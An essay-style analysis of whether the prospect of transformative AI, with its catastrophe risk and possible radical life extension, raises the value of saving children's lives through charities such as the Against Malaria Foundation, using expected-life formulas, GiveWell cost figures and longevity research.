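# Saving lives now so that people survive into a future after transformative AI

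## The argument and the background it needs

Charities that prevent early deaths usually measure their results in years of life gained, which they estimate from today's life tables. If artificial intelligence transforms medicine within a few decades, those tables could be badly wrong for anyone young enough to see it. A child saved from malaria this year might live for centuries, or might die at fifteen along with nearly everyone else. Some writers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money does the most good, think the chance of a much longer life makes saving lives now worth far more than the standard estimates imply.

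Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Its arrival is the date, T years from now, when it begins to change health and living standards, which may come well after a laboratory first builds the system. Timelines are a forecaster's probabilities for the date of arrival. Other writers use "timelines" more loosely. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses "medium timelines" for a world in which AI can do all AI research and development by the end of 2035. AI could reach that point some time before it brings new medicine to a clinic in Zambia. A catastrophe is an outcome of transformative AI in which nearly everyone alive dies, and c is its probability given arrival.

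### The premises

The argument for saving lives now runs as follows.

1. A donation averts a death today.
2. The person who would have died is still alive at arrival.
3. Arrival goes well, so no catastrophe follows.
4. The new medicine and the new wealth reach that person.
5. The life they add has great value.

If all five hold, the donation bought much more than the life tables indicate.

Premises 1 through 4 are factual claims, though most are forecasts. The probability of the whole chain is the product of each premise's probability given the ones before it, so a donor who is fairly confident of every step may have only modest confidence in it. Premise 1 also implicitly requires that the person would otherwise die before transformative AI arrives, because the AI might have prevented a later death anyway. A toddler who would die of malaria within the next year or two easily meets this condition,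 but a sixty-year-old who would die of heart disease in 2050 may not.

Premises 3 and 4 are easy to confuse but should be kept separate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers the question from the perspective of people already alive, describes how medicine might restore ailing joints and clogged arteries to a youthful state once a superintelligence (an AI far abler than any human) guides the science. Even if that happens, such medicine could reach Boston decades before it reaches rural Zambia, where the child in the example lives.

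Premise 5 raises ethical questions that forecasts of AI progress can't settle. One is whether the nine-hundredth year of a life counts for as much as the ninth. Another is whether it matters that this particular child gets the years, when a rich future society could create new people whose lives would go just as well. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on particular people, here those already alive, so the child's survival counts in full. On an impersonal view, the lives of possible future people count as well, so one life can replace another equally good one, and the child's death may be a much smaller loss to the world than to the child.

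GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs several hundred million dollars a year, similarly separates questions of evidence from moral questions in its ordinary work. It uses evidence to judge how closely a charity's current programme resembles the trials behind it. But before donors can rank charities, they also have to make moral judgments, such as how much a two-year-old's death matters compared with a thirty-year-old's, or with doubling a very poor household's income.

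### How evaluators value an averted death

An intervention averts a death when it prevents someone from dying at a time when they otherwise would have. For example, distributing bed nets lowers the risk of death for thousands of children. Evaluators use trials and mortality data to estimate how many fewer of them will die, but usually nobody can identify which children were saved.

The usual unit is the disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to death or illness. A quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) is a year lived, weighted by its quality, while a plain life-year is unweighted. A disease's toll in DALYs is the number of years its victims lose by dying early plus the severity-weighted years that survivors spend in ill health. For malaria in children under five, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy attributes 98% of the toll to early death, so the total depends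 almost entirely on how long the child would otherwise have lived. On Kenyan life tables, that is another 68 years for the average child under five, though Open Philanthropy notes that the children a programme saves may be sicker than average and die sooner.

Those 68 years already rest on an odd forecast. *Escape Velocity*, by the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2004), explains that demographers normally calculate life expectancy from the death rates of a single year. They imagine someone who faces this year's death rate for 10-year-olds at age 10, this year's rate for 40-year-olds at age 40, and so on. Death rates tend to fall over time, so real people mostly outlive the figure. In effect, an evaluator who uses a life table assumes that medicine will not change for the rest of the child's life. Someone who expects transformative AI needs a different assumption, even if it turns out to be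 more pessimistic.

GiveWell, however, considers more than the years a person has left. Its "moral weights" use a unit equal to the benefit of doubling one person's consumption for one year. Averting the death of a newborn is worth 84 units, of a five-year-old 134 and of a forty-year-old 86. If only remaining years mattered, the newborn would come first. The weights draw partly on surveys in which people compared saving a five-year-old's life with raising someone's consumption. *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*, by IDinsight, the research firm GiveWell commissioned, reports that many respondents rejected the premise of pricing a life. A substantial share chose to save the extra life no matter how many people would receive cash instead. GiveWell later raised its weights for saving lives and ordered new studies in 2025.

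We can't simply apply these weights to a life of a thousand years. GiveWell values a year of healthy life at 2.3 units, which it calculated by dividing the value of averting a death at each age by the years remaining at that age and averaging the results. At that rate, a thousand years would be worth 2,300 units, about seventeen times the weight on averting a five-year-old's death. But 2.3 is an average over lives of ordinary length, so we can't infer from it whether a year in the later centuries should count as much.

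Costs are on firmer ground. The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) pays for insecticide-treated bed nets, mostly for families in sub-Saharan Africa, where malaria kills several hundred thousand young children a year. According to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, which GiveWell last updated in September 2025, the money it directed to AMF from 2022 to 2024 saved a life for about $5,500 on average. One net costs about $6. It therefore takes roughly 900 nets to avert a death, since most of the people who sleep under them would have lived anyway. GiveWell's other three top charities come out somewhat cheaper:

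| Charity | Programme | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Helen Keller Intl | Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 |
| Malaria Consortium | Seasonal malaria medicine | $4,000 |
| New Incentives | Cash incentives for infant vaccination | $4,500 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | Bed nets | $5,500 |

All of these figures are averages over past grants, which GiveWell (2021) rounds up to the nearest $500, and the cost per life saved varies widely between grants. Two grants that GiveWell made to Malaria Consortium in March 2024 paid for medicine at around $3,500 per life saved in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo. The next donation may also buy less than the average past one, because GiveWell tries to fill the most cost-effective funding gaps first and expects cost-effectiveness to decline.

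The second charity in the comparison is GiveDirectly, which gives unconditional cash to people in extreme poverty. Until November 2025, GiveWell used GiveDirectly's main programme as its yardstick for other charities. It now uses a benchmark of about 0.003 units of value per dollar, based on the cost of raising consumption for someone living on $2.15 a day. Based on new research, GiveWell rates GiveDirectly's programme at three to four times that benchmark. The published numbers for nets, 134 units for $5,500, work out to roughly 0.024 units per dollar, or eight times the benchmark. This calculation treats every death averted as a five-year-old's and ignores any benefit other than survival. On GiveWell's weights, then, nets are two to three times as cost-effective as cash even without the AI argument. That argument could change the decision of a donor who puts more weight on income than GiveWell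 does, or who doubts that a small child's death is as bad as 134 doublings of consumption are good.

### Where the idea came from

De Grey's article, published in June 2004, describes the mechanism on which everything later depends. At the ages when most people die, the risk of death rises by about 10% with each year of age. If medicine also cut the risk at every age by 10% a year, the two changes would cancel and a person's own risk would stop rising. De Grey called this rate of progress "actuarial escape velocity". It is now usually called longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year. Near that point, small differences in age matter a great deal. Someone who is already frail when the first therapies arrive gains perhaps two or three decades, while someone a little younger never becomes frail. De Grey estimated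 that the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150, and if this is even roughly right, a person who dies slightly too early to benefit loses centuries of life.

In October of the same year, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman turned this idea into personal advice in a book subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*. *From Fantastic Voyage* sets out their plan as three "bridges". Present-day health measures keep the reader alive until biotechnology matures, and biotechnology does the same until nanotechnology and AI allow radical life extension, medicine that slows or reverses ageing enough for people to live for centuries. Kurzweil and Grossman also reported that many experts expected life expectancy to be rising by more than a year per year within a decade. No such rise was in sight when that decade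 ended in 2014, which is a reason for caution about the same forecast with a later date.

Applying this to charity took longer. In January 2019 Fight Aging!, a news site about longevity science, published *Effective Altruism and Effective Research for Human Longevity*, which presented two assessments, one of them a framework for valuing research on ageing. By the framework's estimate, saving a life ordinarily averts 30 to 80 DALYs, whereas a person who reaches escape velocity gains about 1,000 QALYs. The thousand comes from the death rate of people in their twenties, roughly one in a thousand per year. If that risk never rose with age, the average person would live about a thousand years. The framework used this number to value research that brings escape velocity sooner. The same arithmetic applies to keeping someone alive until then, but the framework did not use it for that.

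The other assessment came from Open Philanthropy, whose staff knew of no promising research that would let people live indefinitely within a few decades, unless science sped up exceptionally by historical standards. Anyone who expects transformative AI soon expects that kind of speedup.

People were making this argument explicitly by 2022. In July of that year, Tristan Cook argued in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* that funders of global health and animal welfare should move some money towards programmes that produce benefits quickly, because the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) might cut off the benefits of slow programmes such as education. A commenter argued instead that if a superintelligence with good aims were close, merely delaying deaths until it appeared would probably save those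 lives outright. That might make some cheap, short-lived measures attractive, such as a year of HIV treatment or flimsy nets that last only a year.

In a second exchange, on 27 October 2022, OscarD (2022) argued in *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* that the rate at which GiveWell discounted future benefits, then 4% a year, was too low. Only 1.4 percentage points of that rate covered the chance that some upheaval would stop the benefits from materialising. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra had recently given a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040, which alone works out at about 3.8% a year if the annual chance stays constant for 18 years. A higher discount rate would lower the estimated cost-effectiveness of programmes with distant payoffs. At 7%, the estimate for deworming charities would fall by nearly half.

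Within hours a commenter, MichaelStJules, pointed out that the adjustment might go the other way for life-saving charities. The people they save could live longer and better because of transformative AI, so perhaps a donor should discount only by the probability of extinction or global catastrophe. MichaelStJules also warned that transformative AI could take years to have much effect in the poorest countries. OscarD conceded both points and wondered whether the best guess for the life expectancy of someone alive today should be over 100 years, "maybe far more". This exchange contains most of the current argument. In 2026 Cleo Nardo used it to advise donors to prefer life-saving charities such as AMF to welfare-raising ones such as GiveDirectly unless their timelines are very long, and supported the advice with a small model of lifetime welfare.

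The opposing argument starts from MichaelStJules's exception for catastrophe. If transformative AI arrives in ten years and kills nearly everyone, a five-year-old saved by a bed net today dies at fifteen. Saving the child was still good, but it added ten years of life instead of the 68 predicted by the life table, or about a seventh as many. Mikhail Samin asked in 2022 how the ranking of charities would change if everyone they saved died within a decade. Short timelines complicate a donor's decision because they make it very likely that the child will still be alive when transformative AI arrives, but also leave the child the fewest years if its arrival goes badly.

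## Setting up the calculation for one life

One formula can account for both of these effects of short timelines. It starts with R, the number of years the child would live if transformative AI never came.

### The basic formula

R comes from a life table and is the average number of further years that five-year-olds would live if one year's death rates applied throughout their lives. According to the United Nations' *Life expectancy at specified ages for each sex*, five-year-old boys in Burkina Faso could expect to live another 60.9 years in 2019, and girls another 64.7. Both figures are slightly higher than for newborns, because a five-year-old has already survived the most dangerous years. The figure was 54.0 for boys in Mozambique in 2014 and 68.7 for girls in Niger in 2012, so 60 is a reasonable round number for the base case.

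Ordinary medical progress would probably raise these figures somewhat. In Japan, life expectancy at birth rose from 82.3 years in 2005 to 84.6 in 2019, according to Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* (2017). A donor could raise R by a few years to allow for this, but doing so makes little difference.

Now suppose that transformative AI arrives T years from now. The expected number of years gained, V, is:

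V = T + (1 − c) × [a × L + (1 − a) × (R − T)]

The child first lives T ordinary years. A catastrophe then kills the child with probability c, so everything after T is multiplied by 1 − c. With probability a, a surviving child has access to radical life extension and lives another L years on average. The base case sets L at 1,400, roughly the life expectancy of someone whose yearly risk of death never rises above that of a healthy young adult. A survivor without access lives the remaining R − T years of an ordinary life. All of V counts as the donation's effect because the child would otherwise die now.

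In the base case, R is 60, T is 10 and L is 1,400. Three settings show how the formula behaves:

- Full access and no catastrophe: 10 + 1 × [1 × 1,400 + 0 × 50] = 1,410 years.
- No access and no catastrophe: 10 + 1 × [0 × 1,400 + 1 × 50] = 60 years.
- Full access and a 50% risk of catastrophe: 10 + 0.5 × [1 × 1,400 + 0 × 50] = 710 years.

Without access or catastrophe, the result is R, because transformative AI hasn't changed how long this child lives, even if it has changed a great deal elsewhere. In the last setting, a 50% chance that everyone dies still leaves an average nearly twelve times as long as an ordinary remaining life. That average depends on access. Without access, the same 50% risk gives 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 35 years, well below the 60 in the life table.

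### Deaths before arrival and quality of life

The basic formula assumes that the child is certain to live until arrival. UNICEF's *Child and youth mortality age 5–24* gives the risk of dying between those ages in sub-Saharan Africa as 33.9 per 1,000 in 2024, or about 3.4% over twenty years. If the risk is spread evenly, it is a little under 2% over ten years. The Burkina Faso life table implies a similar risk, so the chance of surviving to arrival, s, is about 98% in the base case.

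Two other terms need small corrections. The years before arrival become Y, the average number lived by everyone in the group, including those who die early, which is about 9.9 instead of 10. R − T becomes R′, the ordinary years remaining to someone who has survived to arrival. R′ is slightly larger because the average no longer includes people who died before then. For example, boys in Burkina Faso have 51.9 years left at fifteen, but subtracting ten from the years they have left at five gives 50.9. With these changes, the three settings come to about 1,382, 60 and 696 years.

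However, children saved from malaria may be frailer than average. GiveWell's models assume they are "returned to average life expectancy" (*Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?*, 2024). As a rough proxy for these children, GiveWell looked at survival after a hospital stay. In one Kenyan study, 9.3% of under-fives treated in hospital for severe anaemia died within a year of discharge, compared with GiveWell's estimate of 0.35% a year for under-fives in general. If the child in the base case faced that higher risk for one year and ordinary risks afterwards, s would fall to about 89%, and the result with full access and no catastrophe would be roughly 1,250 years. This is probably too pessimistic for most of the children nets save. GiveWell also found six studies that followed children for more than six years after they received nets early in life. The survival benefit lasted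 in all six, though the studies were small and not randomised.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* uses almost the same formula to work out when to launch a superintelligence. Expected life is the years before launch, plus 1,400 years multiplied by the chance of living until launch and by the chance that the launch doesn't kill everyone. The formula has no term for access, so it assumes every survivor gets the medicine. It also describes an average living person, with 40 years left and a constant 2.5% yearly risk of death. That gives about a 22% chance of dying within ten years, which is far too high for a typical five-year-old.

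The same paper gives life before and after superintelligence different quality weights. Adding weights to the formula for the child gives:

V = q₀ × Y + s × (1 − c) × [a × q₁ × L + (1 − a) × q₂ × R′]

Here q₀ is the quality of a year before arrival, q₁ the quality of a year with radical life extension, and q₂ the quality of a year for a survivor without it. q₂ is separate because new wealth might reach a village that the new medicine doesn't. If q₀ is 1 and q₁ is 2, the basic formula's 710 years at a 50% catastrophe risk become 1,410 quality-weighted years. These weights can exceed 1, unlike those in standard QALYs, which are capped at 1 for full health. The formula also counts later years as much as earlier ones, so a donor who disagrees would have to change the formula, not just the weights.

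### More than one arrival date

Nobody knows T, so a donor needs to list several possible dates and give each a probability. The list must include the possibility that transformative AI doesn't arrive in the child's lifetime. The probabilities below are illustrative. The calculation uses the basic formula with all quality weights set to 1, and it assumes 50% access throughout and a catastrophe risk that falls as arrival gets later.

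| Arrival | Probability | Catastrophe risk | Expected years | Probability × years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 5 years | 15% | 40% | 442 | 66 |
| In 10 years | 25% | 30% | 518 | 129 |
| In 20 years | 25% | 20% | 596 | 149 |
| In 40 years | 15% | 10% | 679 | 102 |
| Not in this lifetime | 20% | n/a | 60 | 12 |
| Total | 100% | | | 458 |

For arrival in ten years, the calculation is 10 + 0.7 × [0.5 × 1,400 + 0.5 × 50], or about 518 years. Allowing for deaths before arrival would lower the total from 458 years to roughly 440. A donor who left out the last row and scaled up the others would be assuming that transformative AI is certain to come in time, which would raise the total from 458 years to 558.

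### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time, and leaving the rest of the table alone, gives these totals:

| Input | Lower total | Higher total |
|---|---|---|
| Years after arrival with life extension (L) | 68, if L is 100 | 878, if L is 2,800 |
| Access (a) | 132, if 10% | 785, if 90% |
| Quality of those extended years (q₁) | 248, if half as good as now | 878, if twice as good |
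| Catastrophe risk (c) | 314, if every risk doubles | 603, if there is none |
| No arrival in this lifetime | 309, if 50% | 533, if 5% |
| Ordinary years (R) | 453, if 50 | 462, if 68 |
| Arrival dates (T) | 457, if all are 3 years earlier | 460, if all are 3 years later |

About 92% of the original total comes from the years with radical life extension. Those years are the product of several inputs, so halving L, access or the chance of avoiding catastrophe removes nearly half the total. R, which an evaluator would ordinarily care about most, has little effect. The order of the upper rows depends partly on the range chosen for each input, so someone with a wider range for catastrophe risk would rank it higher.

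The arrival date matters so little because, for a five-year-old, a three-year delay only adds three ordinary years before the extended ones begin. The table overstates even this tiny gain, since a few more children would die while waiting. The date matters much more if it also changes the catastrophe risk. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* treats the higher risk of AI takeover under short timelines as important. In the table of arrival dates, the child can expect 237 more years if arrival comes in 40 years than if it comes in 5, but the difference would be only about 25 years if the catastrophe risk were 40% in both cases.

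Testing one input at a time can also hide how inputs interact. Raising access from 10% to 90% adds about 650 years when L is 1,400, but fewer than 30 when L is 100. A donor who doubts that medicine will ever add centuries therefore has little reason to spend time estimating who would have access to it.

### Treating arrival as a single outcome

The total of 458 years is an average over very different lives, and the median outcome is an ordinary life of 60 years. In the illustrative table, the child has a 20% chance of dying in a catastrophe, a 30% chance of living 1,400 years or more, and a 50% chance of living the ordinary 60 years, either because transformative AI doesn't arrive in time or because its medicine never reaches the child.

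The calculation should separate the possible effects of transformative AI rather than assign a single effect to its arrival. OscarD's proposal to raise GiveWell's discount rate initially treated arrival as an upheaval that stops a charity's benefits. Someone expecting a cure for ageing would treat the same event as an enormous extension of those benefits. In the base case, the first assumption gives 10 years and the second gives 1,410.

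Averaging the two outcomes too early can also give the wrong answer. With full access and a 50% catastrophe risk, the child lives either 10 or 1,410 years after the rescue, for an average of 710. Suppose a donor decides to count only the first 200 of those years. The two outcomes then count as 10 and 200 years, which average to 105. Applying the limit to the 710-year average instead would incorrectly give 200.

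*My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, a simulation by a pseudonymous author, keeps the outcomes apart. For an American born in 2001, using forecasts from 2023, it gives five:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Dies before AGI | 10% |
| Dies from AGI | 35% |
| Survives AGI, but nobody ever solves ageing | 11% |
| Survives AGI, but dies before ageing is solved | 1% |
| Lives to see ageing solved | 43% |

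The forecasts are old and several inputs are guesses. With longer timelines and a much lower catastrophe risk, the chance of dying from AGI fell to between 1% and 4% for most people. The five outcomes are still a useful checklist for building a new model, although a model for a child in Zambia should also separate whether a treatment exists from whether the child can get it.

### Multiplying averages

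Multiplying the average chance of avoiding catastrophe by the average chance of access works only if the two are uncorrelated. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, governments handle the transition well, and the chances of avoiding catastrophe and of access are both 90%. In the other, they handle it badly, and both chances are 10%. Each chance averages 50%, and putting those averages into the base case gives about 370 years. Calculating each future separately gives about 1,149 years in the good one and 29 in the bad one, for an average of nearly 590. Using the averages understates the value by more than a third because access is more likely in the same future in which people are more likely to survive.

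The error can also be an overestimate. On the Burkina Faso life table, a sixty-year-old man has about a 70% chance of living another ten years and almost no chance of living another forty. Suppose transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in ten years, with a 50% risk of catastrophe, or in forty years, with a 10% risk. Averaged over the two dates, he has a 35% chance of living until it arrives, and the world has a 70% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Multiplying these averages gives 24.5%. But he will almost certainly die before the later, safer arrival, so his actual chance of living to see a good outcome is about half of 70% × 50%, or 17.5%.

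The remedy is to finish the calculation for each possible future before averaging, as in the table of arrival dates. In each of its many runs, the simulation draws an arrival date, checks whether the person has died by then, and uses the odds of surviving AGI for that date. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* links date and risk with an equation in which the probability of catastrophe falls by a fixed fraction each year. A probability that started at 50% and fell by a tenth each year would be about 17% after ten years. A donor who changed T in such a model would therefore have to change c as well.

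## Estimating what medicine after transformative AI could add

The base case gives a survivor with radical life extension another 1,400 years, assuming that medicine stops ageing altogether. Most of the value in the calculations so far comes from those years.

### Where the 1,400 years come from

In rich countries, a healthy person in their early twenties has a 0.05% to 0.08% chance of dying in any given year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* uses 0.07% and assumes that rejuvenation medicine would keep the risk at that level permanently. If the risk is the same every year, life expectancy is one divided by that risk, which is a little over 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007). A risk of 0.05% would give 2,000 years, and 0.08% would give 1,250. At 0.07% a year, about 7% of people would die in the first century and half within about 990 years, while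 one in eight would live past 3,000.

Bostrom calls the 1,400-year figure conservative because a superintelligence could also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides, but it isn't obviously conservative for a child in rural Zambia. According to UNICEF's figures, an average of about 0.17% of people aged 5 to 24 in sub-Saharan Africa die each year. If that rate stayed constant throughout life, life expectancy would be only about 580 years. Stopping ageing wouldn't by itself make roads or childbirth safer, so a donor who uses 1,400 years for this child is also assuming that the child's surroundings will become as safe as a rich country's are now.

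It also matters a great deal whether ageing stops or only slows. As de Grey noted, the risk of death rises by about 10% with each year of age over much of adult life. Take a twenty-year-old in a rich country whose risk is 0.07% a year, and suppose that a fifth of that risk comes from ageing and grows every year while the rest stays constant. This simple model gives the following life expectancies:

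| Yearly growth in the risk from ageing | Average years left at age 20 |
|---|---|
| 10% (roughly as now) | 61 |
| 5% | 105 |
| 1% | 335 |
| None | 1,400 |

Even medicine that removed nine-tenths of the yearly growth in the risk of death would deliver less than a quarter of the 1,400 years.

### What curing diseases would add

A cure for one disease barely changes that growth. Demographers estimate how much a cure would add to life expectancy by recalculating a life table without the deaths from one cause. *The impact of the major causes of death on life expectancy*, which applies this method to sixty years of data from China, explains that the method accounts for competing risks, meaning that people who no longer die of the disease can still die of something else.

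Eliminating one major cause of death would add only a few years to life expectancy, according to estimates from three places. *Analysis of Sex, Age and Disease Factors Contributing to Prolonged Life Expectancy* estimates that eliminating all cancer deaths in Japan in 1995 would have added 3.8 years to life expectancy at birth for males and 2.8 for females. *Potential gains in life expectancy by eliminating deaths from cardiovascular diseases* estimates that eliminating chronic ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the heart's blood supply, would have added about 3.6 years in Slovakia in 2012–2014. *Analysis of death causes of residents in poverty-stricken Areas in 2020* estimates similar gains in Liangshan, a much poorer prefecture in China, where life expectancy would have risen from 76.3 years to 79.0 without heart disease, or to 78.0 without cancer.

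Someone who avoids a fatal heart attack at 80 still has an 80-year-old's brain, lungs and immune system. If the risk of death grows by 10% a year, it doubles about every seven years, so even a medicine that halved the risk from every cause at every adult age would add only about seven years of life. Curing several diseases together adds more than the sum of the estimated gains from curing each alone, because someone saved from cancer no longer dies of heart disease instead. But the gain from curing diseases without solving ageing is still limited. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a case in which ageing remains unsolved and life expectancy rises by 20 years.

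### Whether medicine could slow ageing soon

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* makes the best-known case that medicine could advance quickly after transformative AI. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, which stands to benefit from such optimism, and he describes his predictions as guesses. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Besides analysing data, these AIs would design experiments, direct laboratory robots and human staff, and invent new ways to measure what happens inside cells.

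Amodei estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a broad tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. A small number of scientists make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used for general gene editing. Since many such discoveries don't depend on one another, a large number of able researchers could pursue them at the same time. Amodei concludes that powerful AI could speed up these discoveries at least tenfold, and so fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical of getting a century's progress in a single year, because some experiments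 have to wait for the results of others.

Amodei predicts that human lifespan will double to about 150 years. He calls this "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 during the twentieth century. This seems to me the weakest step in the argument, because that rise came largely from preventing deaths in childhood, a gain that can't be repeated.

Amodei accepts that slowing ageing would need different methods, and says there is "certainly no guarantee" that biology allows the next step, in which people live as long as they want.

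S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues made the opposing case in a 2024 paper, *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the 21st Century*, which studied Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest lives. Life expectancy in the longest-living populations had risen by an average of only six and a half years since 1990, according to the University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. Olshansky had argued in 1990 that life expectancy was nearing a ceiling of about 85. He thinks medicine now yields smaller and smaller gains because ageing itself has become the main obstacle.

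*Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article from the longevity advocacy site Lifespan.io, reports the paper's estimate that, on average, 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys in the populations studied can expect to reach 100. According to the paper, raising women's life expectancy from 88 to 89 would take a 20% cut in their death rates from all causes, and a life expectancy of 110 would require cures for most of today's major causes of death. The paper uses "radical life extension" to mean life expectancy rising by about 0.3 years per calendar year, or three years a decade, which is a much lower bar than living for centuries.

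Critics mostly accept these data but object to the paper's title. De Grey told Lifespan.io that the paper gives no basis for calling a breakthrough against ageing implausible. The biologist William Mair argues this more carefully in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024). Mair notes that no public health strategy set out to slow ageing between 1990 and 2019, so data from those years can't show whether slowing it would work. The paper itself calls radical extension implausible "unless the process of biological aging can be slowed". Willcox, one of its co-authors, thinks that slowing ageing might add decades of healthy life, though JABSOM (2024), the University of Hawaii's medical school, reports that Willcox expects this to take years and perhaps decades.

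The two sides therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest. The demographic evidence does limit how much we could gain if AI merely speeds up the medicine we already have. At the pace of 1990 to 2019, a century of progress would add about 22 years to life expectancy, even if AI compressed it into a decade. But we have to look at biology to judge whether a far more capable researcher could find a way to slow ageing, because the demographic evidence is of very little help there.

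Research on animals gives some reason to think that medicine could slow human ageing. Coey (2026) points out that the risk of death rises little or not at all with age in naked mole-rats and some turtles and tortoises, so at least one mammal already ages very slowly. In the US National Institute on Aging's tests on mice, the most effective drug so far, rapamycin, lengthens life by about 10%. Amodei cites drugs that raise the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%. But mole-rats inherit their slow ageing, and giving the same trait to a person who is already alive is a very different task. Even if a 10% gain in mice carried over to people in full, it would add only about eight years to an eighty-year life.

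Medicine could greatly extend lives without stopping ageing at once if new therapies kept arriving fast enough to offset it. This is called longevity escape velocity, a name that makes it sound more secure than it is. A rocket that reaches escape velocity will leave the Earth even if its engines stop, but people would start ageing again if researchers stopped finding new therapies. If progress held a fifteen-year-old's risk of death steady for fifty years and then ended, that person would start to age normally and gain about fifty years rather than a thousand.

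### The steps that intelligence may not shorten

Even if an AI worked out how to slow ageing, someone would have to show that the treatment was safe and effective, and then make enough of it. Animal experiments can take months or more. Human trials often take years, and the most direct test of an anti-ageing drug is to wait and see when people die. In a trial of a thousand healthy fifty-year-olds, only a handful would die each year. Researchers could get a faster answer from people in their late eighties, roughly a tenth of whom die each year, but the result would mainly show whether the drug helps people who are already old.

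A good biomarker would help more. This is a measurement, perhaps from a blood sample, that shows within months how fast someone is ageing. Amodei thinks it may be the most important missing tool, provided that it still tracks ageing once drug developers start trying to improve their scores on it. Otherwise a drug might improve the measurement without making the patient healthier. But researchers need to compare a biomarker with how long people live to find out whether they can trust it, so some of the wait would remain.

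Amodei also argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. A drug with a large effect needs fewer patients and is approved faster, as the COVID-19 vaccines were in nine months. On this view, a new drug might take about a year from start to finish. But the vaccine trials could produce results within months because people were catching COVID-19 quickly, an advantage that trials of a drug for ageing would lack.

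Rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is going through these steps now. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to find the drug's target and design the molecule. On 9 September, the company announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says AI can take a project from nothing to a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months, but that development then moves at the usual pace.

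According to *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026), the trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks each at about 50 sites. The company expects to enrol the last patient in November 2028, see initial results in December 2029 and win approval in September 2030. It identified the target at the end of 2019, so the whole process would take almost eleven years. Recruiting patients accounts for more than two of those years, and more money or a more effective drug could probably shorten that stage. The 52 weeks of treatment are harder to cut. The disease typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis, which makes a benefit far easier to detect than it would be for ageing. Zhavoronkov hopes the drug will turn out to act on ageing more broadly, but says the company still needs to run several experiments to prove it.

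Human tests of rejuvenation have just begun. In June 2026, Life Biosciences, a company in Boston, announced that it had treated the first person in a trial of partial reprogramming, which switches on three genes to make old cells behave like young ones. As Ledford reported in *World-first* (2026), the trial will treat up to 12 people with glaucoma or another condition that damages the optic nerve. A virus carries the genes into the eye. The genes stay on only while the patient takes an antibiotic, because researchers fear reprogramming could turn some cells cancerous. The company's chief scientist said it was "not looking at whole-body rejuvenation at this point in time".

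By October, three participants had tolerated the first dose well, with some signs of a change in their field of vision, according to The Biotech Times' *Life Biosciences reports Phase 1 ER-100 data in glaucoma* (2026), which drew on the company's announcement. Results from three people provide little evidence about safety and none about lifespan. But researchers have begun to test one possible route in humans before transformative AI arrives, so an AI would not have to start from nothing.

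### Whether the medicine would reach the child

The best reason to set access, a, high is that the child doesn't have to be among the first patients. In the base case, the child still has fifty ordinary years left at arrival, in which the treatment could reach them. Patents expire, manufacturers build more factories, and a society with transformative AI might be rich enough to treat everyone at trivial cost. Amodei says medicines have an unusually good record of reaching patients compared with other technologies. Much would depend on the form of the treatment, since a village health worker could hand out a pill far more easily than provide a gene therapy that needs a specialist and follow-up visits.

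There are also good reasons for a low value. The donor's case rests on a child who would die without a six-dollar bed net or a course of malaria medicine, and a world that fails to deliver these might also fail to deliver a treatment for ageing. Mousa, a programme officer at a global health funder, expects that if AI compresses decades of progress in biology into a few years, the main constraint will shift from discovery to approval and distribution, particularly for the global poor. Poor countries might also lose jobs and tax revenue as AI automates remote work and factories move back to rich countries, which would weaken the health systems that have to deliver the treatment.

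The treatment could also be expensive. Coey argues that as people get richer, they come to value another year of life more than another car or television, so they may spend a very large share of their income on staying alive. Americans already spend about 18% of national income on health. If life extension took a third of an American's income, somebody living on $2.15 a day would need donors or governments to pay for it.

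### Low, middle and high settings

To include a delay, let D be the number of years between arrival and the child's first treatment, and p the chance of surviving that wait. L now counts the years after treatment begins:

V = T + (1 − c) × [a × (D + p × L) + (1 − a) × (R − T)]

This slightly overstates the total, because it counts the full wait even for the few who die during it. The settings below are for the child in the base case, with no catastrophe. The values for access and delay are judgements, since nobody has distributed a treatment for ageing.

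| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years after treatment begins (L) | 40 | 100 | 1,400 |
| Access (a) | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Delay after arrival (D) | 30 years | 15 years | 5 years |
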